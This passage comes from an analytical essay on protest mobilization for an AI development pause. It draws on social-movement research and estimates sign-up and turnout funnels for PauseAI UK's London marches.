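| A new warning raises her rating of a pause to 10 | 0.20 | −1 | −1 | −1.80 |
| She thinks a large march would have a 50% chance of winning a pause | 0.90 | −1 | −1 | −1.10 |
| She also thinks a large march is 80% likely | 3.60 | −1 | −1 | 1.60 |
| A friend she likes wants her to come | 0.18 | 1 | −1 | 0.18 |
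| The march aims at a debate in Parliament, which she rates at 6 and thinks 40% likely | 2.40 | −1 | −1 | 0.40 |

A more alarming warning about AI does little to persuade a potential supporter to march. Convincing her that a pause is possible would help much more, but it wouldn't be enough if she expected a small crowd. A friend's request can get her to march without changing her opinions about AI, which is one reason personal requests work so well.

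The last row is probably the most useful to organizers. The Dutch opponents of cruise missiles also marched for less than they ultimately wanted, and PauseAI made a similar choice in London when it asked company heads only to support a pause in principle.

The numbers are invented, and people don't fill in a table before deciding whether to go to a protest. The formula can also give strange results if we take it literally. If a pause would save eight billion lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of success would outweigh any amount of teasing. Some committed activists do seem to reason this way, but a scale that stops at 10 describes most people better.

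### Marching without much hope

A sympathizer who thinks a pause is impossible may still march. *Why people protest* (Walgrave et al., 2010) distinguishes instrumental motives, which concern what a protest might achieve later, from expressive ones, which the act of protesting satisfies. People may march against a war to show that they are angry, or because they feel they ought to. In 2007, hundreds of thousands of Burmese protested against a military junta that put down opposition by force, with very little chance of success.

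In the formula, an expressive motive counts as a personal reward. If a sense of duty is worth 2 points to the teacher, her total rises from −1.82 to 0.18 and she goes, even though she is still convinced the protest won't work.

This suggests that organizers can reach fatalists without first winning an argument about geopolitics, by asking them to say publicly what they already believe. But a sense of duty that strong is probably rare among people who have only told a pollster that they favor a pause. It is more likely to explain why a few dozen people turn up every time than to bring in thousands of new ones.

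### Anger, shared identity and belief in the group

Klandermans's critics found his account too individualistic because it describes a person adding up costs and benefits alone. Psychologists have since studied how people feel and act as members of groups. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined the results of studies on three predictors of collective action: a sense of injustice, identification with a group, and efficacy, meaning the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together. The analysis used 182 estimates, 65 for injustice, 53 for efficacy and 64 for identity. A study that measured more than one predictor counts under each one it measured.

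They expressed the strength of each relationship as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. By convention, .10 is small, .30 is medium and .50 is large.

| Predictor | All samples | Grievance over a particular issue or event | Lasting disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | .35 | .41 | .28 |
| Efficacy | .34 | .39 | .25 |
| Identity | .38 | .40 | .39 |

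To see what .34 means, suppose that 100 of 200 people believe in their group's power, and that 100 of the 200 take part in some action. About 67 of the participants would be believers and 33 would not. The belief helps, but many people take part without it, and many who have it don't take part.

The correlation was .49 when studies measured feelings about injustice, such as anger and resentment, and .34 when they measured only the judgment that something was unfair. Political identification, either with a movement or as an activist, had a correlation of .43, compared with .34 for identification with a disadvantaged group.

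Many of these studies measured what people intended to do. The correlations were .36 or .37 for intentions and between .21 and .30 for what people had done. With a correlation of .21, the split in the example above would be about 60 to 40. The gap was no longer statistically clear once van Zomeren and colleagues adjusted for whether a study was an experiment, so its size is uncertain. Even so, asking sympathizers whether they would march probably makes belief in success look more important than it is.

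Identity also seems to strengthen people's sense of injustice and efficacy. Van Zomeren and colleagues fitted a model to the 27 samples that measured all three predictors. Identity had a direct effect of .21 on collective action. It also predicted injustice (.26) and efficacy (.19), each of which had an effect of .28 on action. These indirect effects add up to about .13 (.26 × .28 + .19 × .28), so more than a third of identity's total effect of .34 comes from making people feel more wronged and more capable.

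Most research on protest concerns groups that already existed and had something to resent, such as students, nurses or ethnic minorities. The AI pause movement fits this pattern poorly. Few people think of "people worried about superintelligence" as a group they belong to. A forecast of extinction also probably frightens people more than it angers them, whereas an illustrator whose work an AI company has copied has an obvious reason to be angry. This may partly explain why more immediate grievances are so common on the movement's marches.

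The movement's grievance is closer to an issue-based one, such as van Zomeren and colleagues' example of residents facing a planned wind farm, than to a long-standing inequality. They found that a sense of injustice and the belief that a group can succeed had stronger effects on collective action in issue-based cases. If the same holds for AI, persuading sympathizers that a pause can be won should do more to mobilize them than it would in a struggle against a long-standing inequality.

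### Does a larger expected crowd bring more people?

The teacher is more willing to go if she expects a bigger crowd. Many economists and political scientists assume that protest usually works this way, because a large protest is safer, more enjoyable and more likely to succeed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a well-known example in 1978. Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must join before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, one person starts, the next follows, and soon all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, nobody joins the first person.

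On this view, we can learn very little from a crowd of 300 about how many people would come to a larger march, because a movement could have thousands of supporters who are each waiting for the others to go.

Olson's argument implies the opposite, since people who expect a large crowd can leave the work to others. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested the two ideas in Hong Kong, where pro-democracy marches took place every July 1. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go, and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. Students who guessed correctly earned a small bonus.

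The true share was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two thirds of the students this figure and reminded them of their own guesses. After the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. The final sample was 1,234 students.

Most students had guessed too low, by an average of about nine percentage points. After learning the figure, they expected a higher turnout and became less likely to go themselves. Students who had guessed too high, by an average of about 19 points, then expected a lower turnout and became more likely to go. Both groups acted as if others' participation could replace their own.

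The design rules out some easy explanations. Telling people that a protest is popular could improve their opinion of the cause, or make them think the researchers want them to attend. Either would have made the students who got good news more likely to march, but they were less likely to. The main weakness is that only 3% of the students marched, around 37 people, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

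Cantoni and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the result. Students may treat a big turnout as a public good that others can supply. They also believed that a larger protest was more likely to provoke a crackdown, though also more likely to succeed. And marching in a small crowd is a stronger sign of a person's convictions than marching in a large one. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did.

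Cantoni and colleagues think their result reflects a long-running movement in a place that then protected the right to demonstrate. In a one-off uprising against a dictator, they expect people to wait for others to join instead.

Experiments in Germany also had mixed results. Hager and colleagues (2022), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, gave supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning movement a low or high estimate of turnout before protests that faced counterprotests. Left-leaning supporters became more willing to protest when they expected more people on their own side, while right-leaning supporters became less willing. The size of the opposing crowd made no difference. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that social motives are stronger on the left. The experiments measured willingness to protest, which is easier to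 change than attendance.

So learning that others will come can raise or lower attendance, and which it does seems to depend on why people march. For a movement of a few hundred people, I think good news about turnout would more often raise attendance, for three reasons.

Small AI protests differ from the 2016 Hong Kong march in three ways that may affect whether people want to go. First, the temptation to leave it to others should be weak, because nobody can reasonably think that a march of 300 already has enough people. One extra person adds about 0.3% to a crowd that size, but only 0.004% to the 26,000 who marched in Hong Kong. Second, marchers in London and San Francisco have much less reason than those in Hong Kong to fear a crackdown, so a larger crowd adds little risk. Third, a tiny march looks odd to outsiders. This may attract people who want to show how strongly they feel, but it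 probably puts off the much larger number who are only mildly in favor.

None of the experiments involved a movement this small, so this is a guess. If it is right, organizers should say different things to different people. PauseAI UK's hundred or so regulars already expect a modest crowd, and may respond well to being told how much each of them adds to it. Someone who has never been to a protest needs to hear that a few hundred people have already signed up. Both messages have to be true, because an organizer who promises thousands and draws 300 will find it harder to persuade the same people next time.

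Organizers can also call a march that goes ahead only if enough people commit to it. That removes the risk of standing in an embarrassingly small group, though the march may never happen. Committing takes little effort, but a planned march on Washington against superintelligence had only a little over 1,000 commitments when one supporter checked in 2026.

### What reluctant sympathizers of other causes say

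In *I Don't Really Want to Be Associated With the Self-Righteous Left Extreme*, Stuart, Thomas and Donaghue (2018) surveyed 112 Australians who cared about causes such as conservation and poverty. Most had signed petitions or given money, but only 28% had ever attended a protest. When asked what held them back apart from time, money and travel, 73 of the 101 people counted for that question named a reservation.

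| Reservation | Times mentioned | Part of Klandermans's formula |
|---|---|---|
| It won't achieve anything | 18 | Collective |
| Extremists or factions in the group | 18 | Social |
| Stigma, reputation or stereotypes of protesters | 12 | Social |
| Losing their independence in a group | 11 | Personal |
| Trouble at work because of their views | 6 | Social |

People's reasons fit Klandermans's motives only roughly. For example, those who worried about extremists often also doubted that protesting would be effective, because they feared that a radical fringe would discredit the cause. One woman didn't want to get "mixed up with a crowd of professional demonstrators."

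Stuart and colleagues call this motivated inaction, meaning that people deliberately stay away for reasons other than apathy. The same people often thought well of collective action in general. When asked about working in groups, they mentioned 56 times that groups are more effective or powerful. So when such a person tells an organizer that "protests don't work", they may be objecting to protesters.

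The counts are a poor guide to how common each reservation is, because the study used a small convenience sample, about half of it students, and its question invited people to think of a concern. It still shows which reasons a sympathizer may have, and sympathizers of the AI pause movement give several of the same ones.

### What AI sympathizers say

The evidence about AI consists of people's own accounts, mostly posts and comments by those who care enough about AI risk to argue about it online. They are better informed than the average sympathizer, more likely to work in technology, and more likely to know someone at PauseAI. Their reasons are worth knowing, but we can't tell from them what share of the public feels the same way.

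Fatalism is one of the most common reasons people don't want to go. In an online discussion about why people who favor pausing AI don't support PauseAI, one person wrote that a pause would need the Trump administration to organize a global treaty against a technology in which the United States leads the world. Another compared the campaigners to Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese soldier who kept fighting in the Philippines for decades because he refused to believe that World War II was over.

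Like the teacher in the example, these people have a high value and a belief near zero. That belief can change, though. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly favored slowing down, which makes a pause look somewhat less far-fetched than it did a year earlier.

Some objections in the same discussion sound similar but are disagreements with the pause itself. One person argued that a pause on companies would move the most advanced research into secret military programs, where safety work would be harder. Someone who believes this thinks a pause would make things worse, so a better invitation won't bring them to a march. Polls that offer a pause as a simple choice can't separate these people from those who only think a pause won't happen.

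Embarrassment may be another reason. A PauseAI US supporter who has defended the group in public admitted to feeling silly about it, because street protests lack the prestige of research and long policy reports. The supporter suspected that many others feel the same.

Staff at AI companies have more to lose. Before the San Francisco march in July, one post addressed their worries about their careers, being photographed, and looking like hypocrites for protesting against work they do themselves. It suggested that they agree to come only if enough colleagues do, since ten employees together are harder to single out than one. Granovetter's threshold also applies here, but the group is small enough that a few conversations could be enough to reach it.

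Going once may reduce the embarrassment. Someone who had attended PauseAI UK protests wrote that they had worried beforehand about what others would think and that the crowd would be angry and extreme. They found thoughtful people there and were glad they went. People who hated the experience may be less likely to write about it, but if protests are often better than people expect, hearing about an earlier march from a friend could encourage others to go.

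Discomfort with the rest of the crowd is harder to fix, because it can grow after the first march. The marcher who came to the February march in London because of extinction disliked most of the speeches, which seemed to be generic complaints about big technology companies, and stayed silent during several chants. This person still felt positive about PauseAI and might return for a march it organized alone, but probably not for one held with a group they disliked.

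Organizers therefore have to weigh the marchers a partner brings against those it drives away. One full-time PauseAI volunteer thought the partnership was worth it because the crowd had grown and the message was only slightly diluted. He added that online AI safety enthusiasts weren't the march's main audience anyway.

More immediate grievances may also bring in fewer people than hoped. A person who worked at PauseAI's international organization for about a year had hoped to recruit people over copyright and then interest them in extinction. The organizers of a Facebook group with 80,000 members, all opposed to AI-generated art, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. The same person now thinks extinction should be central to everything the group does. One failed Facebook post doesn't prove much, since a post is a weak invitation, and the joint march in February did draw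 people with other grievances. But it suggests that people who object to one harm from AI aren't easily persuaded to march about another.

### Supporters who withhold their endorsement

Some people who work on AI safety would like development to slow down but decline to endorse PauseAI. Worry that protest will do harm holds them back more than fatalism or embarrassment does. They say that the movement has limited political influence, and that asking for a pause makes officials less willing to listen to more modest proposals, such as better monitoring of AI systems inside companies. Some object to particular demands, such as asking the more responsible companies to stop on their own. Others suspect that any group with a definite plan would put off many people who like the general idea.

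In Klandermans's formula, these people have a negative belief about the protest. They think a successful march would make their preferred outcome less likely, so the more they value that outcome, the less they want to go. A friendlier or larger crowd wouldn't change this.

The main reply is that modest proposals have also failed. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only very large AI models and mostly required developers to publish safety plans, undergo audits and protect whistleblowers. AI companies fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One advocate of a mass movement concludes that AI safety supporters gain nothing by being moderate and should use public pressure to make stronger measures thinkable. This is a fair objection to assuming that moderation will be rewarded, but one veto is weak evidence that moderate bills will keep failing, and it doesn't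 show that marches would have saved SB 1047.

These holdouts matter even though they are far too few to make up a large crowd. Some understand AI well enough to speak convincingly about its dangers, and many have friends who are worried too. If they stay away and say why, other sympathizers may conclude that the experts don't think marching is a good idea.

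## What stops people who mean to go?

Roughly half to three quarters of the people who sign up for an AI pause march in London seem to turn up. That estimate comes from two protests with uncertain crowd counts, so it could easily be off by ten points or more. Some of those who don't come still want to go on the day but are ill, have to work or can't afford the train. The others have changed their minds.

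Sociologists distinguish between nonconversion, when people who are willing to take part fail to do so, and erosion, when people agree to take part but lose their willingness before the day of the action. A free seat on a coach may solve nonconversion, but it does very little about erosion.

### Changed plans and changed minds

Oegema and Klandermans (1994), in *Why Social Movement Sympathizers Don't Participate*, studied both kinds of loss in the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles. Two years after the demonstration in The Hague, peace groups were collecting signatures for a national petition. The researchers interviewed 224 people in May 1985 and again in November, and distinguished between general support for the movement, preparedness to take part in a specific action, and actual participation.

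Two interviews make it possible to sort the people who were prepared to sign in May.

| In November, the person | Outcome |
|---|---|
| has signed | participation |
| hasn't signed but would still like to | nonconversion |
| hasn't signed and no longer wants to | erosion |

Even two interviews aren't perfect, because a person who forgot to sign may prefer to say that they thought better of it.

Signing a petition takes a minute, so a work shift or a long journey can't have stopped many people from signing. According to Wikipedia, the petition collected more than 3.75 million signatures, equal to about a quarter of the Dutch population and nearly seven times the crowd in The Hague. If 74% of the country opposed the missiles, as in the earlier local survey, about a third of opponents signed and only 5% marched. The petition is therefore useful for studying why people change their minds, but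 it is a poor guide to how many people miss a march because of practical obstacles.

Oegema and Klandermans trace part of the loss to unsupportive friends. *Tekenen voor vrede 1985-1986* ("Signing for peace"), apparently the archived record of the same survey, lists questions about what people around the respondent thought of the missiles and the petition. A person can be prepared to sign in May without having told anybody. By autumn the subject has come up at work and at dinner, and she may have found that her friends think the petition is naive. Stuart and colleagues cite research showing that most people who stay out of collective action come from surroundings that disapprove of it.

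Some of this is probably selection, since people tend to choose friends who share their views. A person with many unsupportive friends may have been less committed from the start, even if she gave the same answer in May as everyone else. But the finding still suggests that organizers shouldn't count on a promise to come, especially one made months in advance. Announcing a march early gives marchers more time to invite others, but it also gives their friends more time to talk them out of going.

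### Volunteers who withdrew from Freedom Summer

The best-known comparison of people who went with people who backed out involves a far more dangerous commitment than joining an AI pause protest. In the summer of 1964, American civil rights groups brought volunteers, most of them students, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. The sociologist Doug McAdam (1986) compared the application forms of 720 people who went and 241 who withdrew. Three quarters of these applicants went, although they had good reason to expect violence.

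Nearly all the applicants strongly supported the cause, so their convictions did little to explain who withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had more civil rights experience, and had stronger ties to other volunteers. This complements the Dutch finding about friends. Someone whose friends are also going has company, and would have to explain to them why she dropped out.

McAdam also looked at biographical availability, or freedom from work and family duties. Married applicants and those with full-time jobs were more likely to go, though one would expect them to withdraw more often. Applicants over 22 were also more likely to go than those aged 18 to 21. Parental opposition may partly explain the age difference. The Jewish Women's Archive writes that many parents, including some who supported the civil rights movement, feared for their children's safety and discouraged them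 from taking part.

Later studies found much the same. Among applicants to harvest brigades in Nicaragua, those with the least flexible jobs were more likely to go than those with the most flexible ones. In an American group fighting a hazardous waste facility, members who were married, had children at home or worked full time were about as involved as other members.

### Why family and work matter earlier

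Small children and Saturday shifts probably do keep some people from protesting. Beyerlein and Hipp (2006), in *A two-stage model for a two-stage process*, point out that the studies that found no such effect included only people who had already applied or joined. People whose family or work duties ruled out a summer in Mississippi never applied. McAdam had suspected this himself, because his applicants were considerably freer of such duties than Americans in general.

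To test the explanation, Beyerlein and Hipp used a 1996 survey of 1,332 American adults, including people with no interest in protest. The survey asked whether they would join a march or demonstration against a government action they strongly opposed, and whether they had joined one in the past five years. About 9% had joined one in that time.

| Would you join a protest? | Share who had protested in the past five years |
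|---|---|
| Definitely not | under 1% |
| Probably not | 3% |
| Probably | 13% |
| Definitely | 23% |

Even among people who said they would definitely go to a protest, more than three quarters hadn't gone to one in five years. This figure doesn't measure turnout for a particular march, because many of them may not have strongly opposed anything the government did, or may not have heard of a protest against it.

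Beyerlein and Hipp then estimated two equations together, one for willingness to protest and one for whether a person had protested, given their willingness. Married people were about 40% less willing to protest than single people, and people with jobs were less willing than students. Neither marriage nor employment had a clear further effect on whether a willing person had protested. Working full time instead of studying lowered willingness by 0.486 on the model's scale, and each unit of willingness raised participation by 0.584, so full-time work lowered participation by about 0.284 (0.486 × 0.584) through its effect on willingness.

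The details don't fit the idea of biographical availability very well. Willingness peaked at about age 44, when people usually have the most responsibilities, and having children made little difference. People with more children aged 6 to 12 were slightly more willing.

The survey recorded people's past protests but their current willingness, marital status and jobs, and someone who marched as a student in 1992 could be a married accountant by 1996. Protesting may also make people more willing to protest again. Beyerlein and Hipp's results held when they assumed that willingness and protest affected each other equally. A bigger concern is that only about 120 people in the survey had protested, so the study could have missed a modest effect of family or work at the second stage. Earlier studies of committed people mostly found no such effect either, which makes a large one unlikely.

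A father who works on Saturdays will probably tell a friend straight away that he can't come to a march. If he says yes, he has most likely already swapped his shift and found a babysitter, so he is about as likely to turn up as a student who says yes. His refusal would usually count in the funnel as a loss of willingness, even though his job and children are practical obstacles. The same problem made the answer "family and personal preoccupations" hard to classify at Three Mile Island.

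Organizers should offer childcare and transport in the invitation. If they mention this help only in the email to people who have signed up, most of the parents who needed it will already have said no.

### How many people who sign up come to AI protests?

Sign-up and attendance figures have been published for two London protests. The first took place outside Google DeepMind in June 2025. A commenter on PauseAI UK's account of its year reported more than 100 sign-ups and a turnout closer to 75, but later in the same comment gave the figure 40 for what seems to be the same protest.

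The figure of 75 is more likely to be right. The commenter gave it when comparing turnout with sign-ups, whereas the 40 comes from a quick list of four numbers, in a comment that ends with a warning that it might contain errors. About 60 volunteers were also in London that month for PauseAI's training conference. If only 40 people protested, at least a third of those volunteers stayed away, even if every protester was one of them. Joseph Miller answered the comment without correcting either number, so the question isn't quite settled.

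If 100 people had signed up, the attendance rate would be 75% with 75 attendees and 40% with 40. Somewhat more than 100 people signed up, so both rates are slightly too high. With 120 sign-ups, they would be 63% and 33%.

For the second protest, the February 2026 march, 227 people signed up on PauseAI's page and about 300 marched. The ratio of marchers to sign-ups, 132%, can't be the turnout rate, mainly because the 300 includes Pull the Plug's supporters, who had a separate sign-up page. Pull the Plug still collects sign-ups on its own site, where *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* is the form for its December march.

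People who come without signing up also raise the apparent rate. Since few people go to protests alone, one person may fill in the form and bring a partner and a flatmate, so that a single sign-up produces three marchers. A better formula is:

attendance rate = (attenders − attenders who didn't sign up) ÷ sign-ups

Nobody seems to have published the number of people who came without signing up. The last column of the table is calculated as if they made up a quarter of the crowd.

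| Protest | Sign-ups | Attenders for a pause | Rate if all of them had signed up | Rate if a quarter hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, higher count | 100 | 75 | 75% | 56% |
| June 2025, lower count | 100 | 40 | 40% | 30% |
| February 2026, half the march | 227 | 150 | 66% | 50% |
| February 2026, two thirds of the march | 227 | 200 | 88% | 66% |

Comparing all the February marchers with the sign-ups on both pages is a way to check the figures without guessing how many marchers came for a pause. Miller said that PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug, so the two pages together had fewer than 454, and the 300 marchers were at least 66% of that total. The true share of sign-ups who marched would be higher if some people signed up on both pages, and lower if some marchers hadn't signed up at all. The crowd count matters more than either, because the lower limit falls to 44% if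 only 200 people marched.

On the higher count for June, sign-ups slightly more than doubled between the two protests, and the number of pause supporters who came doubled. The attendance rate therefore seems to have stayed about the same, though this could be a coincidence because the June crowd included so many conference visitors.

These rates also leave out people who meant to go but never filled in the form and stayed home. If there were 100 such people in February, then 150 of the 327 people who meant to go did so, or 46% instead of 66%. For the attendance step of the four-step model, half is probably a safer estimate than two thirds.

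### Is that a good rate?

There isn't a well-measured attendance rate for free marches to compare this with. Organizers of free events commonly expect many no-shows, but that rule of thumb mostly concerns talks and meetups, where registering may reserve a seat. Nobody needs a ticket for a march, so people who sign up in advance may well be keener than those who register for a free talk.

The available comparisons differ mainly in how much effort it took to state the intention. In the Hong Kong experiment by Cantoni and colleagues, students only had to tick a box in a survey about a march a week away. Of these students, 17% planned to march and 3% did, so at most 18% of the planners went, or fewer if some of the marchers hadn't planned to. The experiment may also have lowered that share, since news of a higher turnout put some students off. Freedom Summer volunteers had to fill in an application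 for a dangerous summer, and 75% of the applicants went.

Signing up for an AI march takes more effort than ticking a box and far less than applying to go to Mississippi, so a rate between 50% and 75% seems about right. Surveys of intentions also need careful reading. Hager and colleagues recruited 1,464 supporters of German movements who had attended an average of five earlier protests. Even in this experienced group, 34% were certain they would attend one of two upcoming protests and 30% hadn't decided. Counting the undecided as intending to go would nearly double the intended turnout and make the later drop-out rate look much higher.

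### Coaches, conferences and company

The transport that PauseAI UK's local groups help arrange should mostly benefit people outside London. A coach carrying 50 people from Manchester would add a sixth to a march of 300 if none of them would have come otherwise. If 20 would have come by train anyway, the coach would add only 30 people. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have come to an AI protest by shared transport, or on how many of them would otherwise have stayed home.

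A coach could also reduce erosion, because people who travel together expect to see each other at the pickup point. If so, it may be worth hiring one even where the train is cheap. Pull the Plug's form requires a postcode, which organizers could use to find where enough people live to fill a coach, but it has no question about whether people need transport.

PauseAI UK holds protests around the time of a conference, so people who are already in town don't have to travel. The June 2025 protest suggests that this raises turnout. About 20 people came to the previous year's London protest, and perhaps 75 came to this one, when 60 conference volunteers were in town. Those visitors could account for the whole increase, in which case we would learn little from it about how many Londoners were willing to come.

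The conference doesn't seem to have improved the attendance rate much. On the simplest reading, the rate was 75% in June, with a conference in the same city, and 66% in February. With counts this rough, the nine-point difference could easily be an error. A conference also can't add more protesters than it has guests. PauseAI UK's plan for a bigger event open to more people would raise that limit, but someone who comes to hear a famous speaker may be less inclined to march afterwards than a volunteer who came to be trained.

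The evidence from the Netherlands and Mississippi suggests that having people to go with matters more than having transport. PauseAI UK held social events throughout 2025, including a launch party for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and credits them with keeping people involved for months and years. Someone who has met other marchers at a party has the kind of ties that McAdam found among the volunteers who went to Mississippi. But the events may also attract people who would have marched anyway, so the group's impression isn't strong evidence that they work.

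Company probably matters most for newcomers. Verhulst and Walgrave (2009), who used 18 surveys of demonstrators in eight countries, assume that first-time protesters face extra barriers between being willing and taking part because protest is unfamiliar. They surveyed people who had made it to a protest, so they can't tell how many newcomers gave up on the way. Their idea is still relevant because PauseAI UK says a large fraction of its members had never done any grassroots campaigning before. A newcomer may not know whether she has to chant or stay until the end, or what to do if she can't find the group. A message the evening before with a meeting point and a volunteer's phone number would answer some of these questions and cost much less than a coach.

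The day of the week may matter too. A San Francisco protest in September 2026 was small, perhaps partly because it was on a Thursday, which organizers had chosen so they could protest beside a conference. Groups that want to confront executives on their way to work have to protest when many of their own supporters are working.

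## At which step does the AI pause movement lose most people?

In Britain, the AI pause movement loses most of its potential marchers after they agree with a pause and before they sign up for a march. That stretch accounts for about 90% of the loss on a logarithmic scale. It includes both being asked to march and wanting to go, and we can't tell which step loses more people because nobody has published how many sympathizers heard about a march in time to join it. If fewer than roughly 70,000 heard in time about the London march of February 2026, the movement lost more people by not reaching them. Otherwise, it lost more because the people it reached didn't want to come.

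### The February march as a funnel

The February march is the only large AI pause protest with both a published number of sign-ups and a usable crowd estimate. The table tracks only people who signed up on PauseAI's page. Measured values were counted, inferred values combine measurements with judgment, and assumed values are guesses.

| Group | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 55,000,000 | 55,000,000 | 55,000,000 | measured, rounded |
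| Sympathizers | 13,750,000 | 22,000,000 | 30,250,000 | inferred from polls |
| Sympathizers reached by an invitation | 2,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | assumed |
| People who signed up | 227 | 227 | 227 | measured |
| People who signed up and marched | 112 | 150 | 200 | inferred |

The last row is based on 150 to 200 pause supporters in a crowd of about 300. The low and middle values rest on the assumption that a quarter of those supporters came without signing up.

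The third row counts any sympathizer who got an invitation before the march, whether from a friend, an email or a post on social media. The low value corresponds to 100 volunteers who each ask 20 acquaintances, and the high value to about one British sympathizer in 22. The evidence for the middle value is weak. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes a widely shared clip, associated with the protest group Pull the Plug, that had more than 300,000 views. If a third of the viewers were British adults and 40% of those sympathized with a pause, the clip reached about 40,000 sympathizers. Views aren't invitations, and some people watch a clip twice, but 40,000 is a fair guess at how many sympathizers one successful post could reach. That is about 20 times the low value and a twenty-fifth of the high one.

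These conversion rates come from the middle values. The last column shows how much each step's share of the loss can change when the other values vary between low and high.

| Step | Conversion rate | People lost | Share of the loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 40% | 33,000,000 | 7% | 5–11% |
| Invitation | 0.18% | 21,960,000 | 49% | 20–77% |
| Willingness (signing up) | 0.57% | 39,773 | 40% | 17–67% |
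| Attendance | 66% | 77 | 3% | 1–5% |

Sympathy and attendance matter little under any of these assumptions. If every adult in Britain had sympathized, and the converts had been as easy to reach and as keen as existing sympathizers, 375 people would have signed up and marched instead of 150. If everyone who signed up had come, 227 would have marched. Both changes together would have produced 568 marchers, nearly four times the actual number but still a tiny share of the people who agree with PauseAI UK.

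The ranges for invitation and willingness overlap almost completely. We have some confidence that these two steps together account for 84% to 94% of the loss, but very little confidence in how that loss divides between them.

### Few requests or weak motivation?

The sign-up page for the February march shows 227 people, which could mean that the organizers reached too few sympathizers or that their message failed to move the ones they reached. If invitations reached only 5,000 sympathizers, 4.5% signed up, which would be a good response to a request to give up a Saturday, and the organizers' main problem was that they knew too few people. If invitations reached 500,000, only one sympathizer in 2,200 signed up, and almost nobody wanted to act on the message.

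If PauseAI UK reached 5,000 people, it could roughly double the march by reaching another 5,000 similar people, but if it reached 500,000, it would probably do better to change what it asks for.

The timing of the sign-ups doesn't settle the question either. PauseAI's page showed 92 people going in early February, so about 60% of the eventual 227 signed up in roughly the last three weeks. Later messages may have reached new people, or people who saw the page in January may have taken a month to decide. An organizer could tell which by comparing sign-ups with the number of people who opened the page each day.

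We can at least calculate where the answer changes. The losses at invitation and willingness are equal when the two conversion rates are equal, which happens at:

break-even reach = √(sympathizers × sign-ups) = √(22,000,000 × 227) ≈ 71,000

The result isn't very sensitive to the polls. The break-even reach is 56,000 with the low estimate of sympathizers and 83,000 with the high estimate.

At the break-even point, about one in 310 of the people reached signs up. This rate is more useful than the reach itself because we have some idea of how people respond to invitations. Someone personally asked by a friend who shares their politics surely has a better than one in 310 chance of saying yes. Someone who scrolls past a post about a march, or hears a sentence about it on the radio, may well have a lower chance. So if "asked" means a personal request, the movement almost certainly loses most people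 because nobody asks them. If it includes everyone who came across the march at all, the movement could lose more people to weak motivation.

Committed volunteers may also inflate the average. About 100 PauseAI UK volunteers reliably turn up when prompted, and if all of them were among the 227 sign-ups, only 127 came from everyone else. With a reach of 40,000, excluding the volunteers lowers the sign-up rate from 0.57% to 0.32%, which is almost exactly the break-even rate. The sympathizers PauseAI UK hasn't met are probably more like the people outside this core group than like its volunteers.

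A large loss at the invitation step also doesn't mean that sign-ups would rise in proportion to invitations, because volunteers' friends are keener than average. If 2,000 requests had produced all 227 sign-ups, the rate would have been 11%. At that rate, asking all 22 million sympathizers would produce 2.5 million sign-ups, which is implausibly many. Some of the people counted as lost at the invitation step would decline if asked, and would then count as lost at the willingness step.

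### Only people within reach of London

The national funnel has no separate row for people kept away by distance. Distance was the real obstacle for a sympathizer in Aberdeen, who would have needed most of a weekend and an expensive ticket to attend the February march. If nobody told her about the march, she counts as a loss at invitation, and if she heard about it and dismissed the idea at once, she counts as a loss at willingness.

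Restricting the funnel to London removes most of this effect. At the middle estimate, London's seven million adults include 2.8 million sympathizers. There is no published breakdown of where the people who signed up live, so the calculation assumes that everyone who was reached or signed up lives in London. The table shows how the split in losses between the two steps changes with the assumed reach, for Britain and for London alone.

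| Sympathizers reached | Share of them who signed up | Britain: loss at invitation | Britain: loss at willingness | London: loss at invitation | London: loss at willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11% | 73% | 17% | 67% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 1.1% | 55% | 35% | 46% | 42% |
| 40,000 | 0.57% | 49% | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| 70,000 | 0.32% | 45% | 45% | 34% | 53% |
| 200,000 | 0.11% | 37% | 53% | 25% | 63% |
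| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 24% | 65% | 10% | 78% |

In the London funnel, the larger loss switches from invitation to willingness at a reach of about 25,000, compared with 71,000 in the national funnel. At the middle value of 40,000, the larger loss is therefore invitation nationally and willingness in London. The conclusion depends on whom we count as a potential marcher, even though the march and the number of sign-ups are the same.

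Neither version is quite right, because some people travel to London for a march. The London column also includes people who came from elsewhere. If only half of the 40,000 lived in London, the London loss at invitation would again be slightly larger than the loss at willingness, even if everyone who signed up was a Londoner. If we guess that 15 million adults live within easy travelling distance of the city, the break-even reach is 37,000, just below the middle value.

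Sympathy and attendance still account for only 9% and 4% of the loss in the London version. But organizers could more plausibly reach a large share of the sympathizers in one city than in a whole country, so willingness would become the main limit sooner.

### What people signed in September

Events in September 2026 very quickly changed how many people were in contact with the movement, so they are a partial test of the funnel. On September 8, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ten days later, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), an article in a local London newspaper, reported that "tens of thousands" of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in recent days. The article didn't attribute the figure to the group or explain what people had signed.

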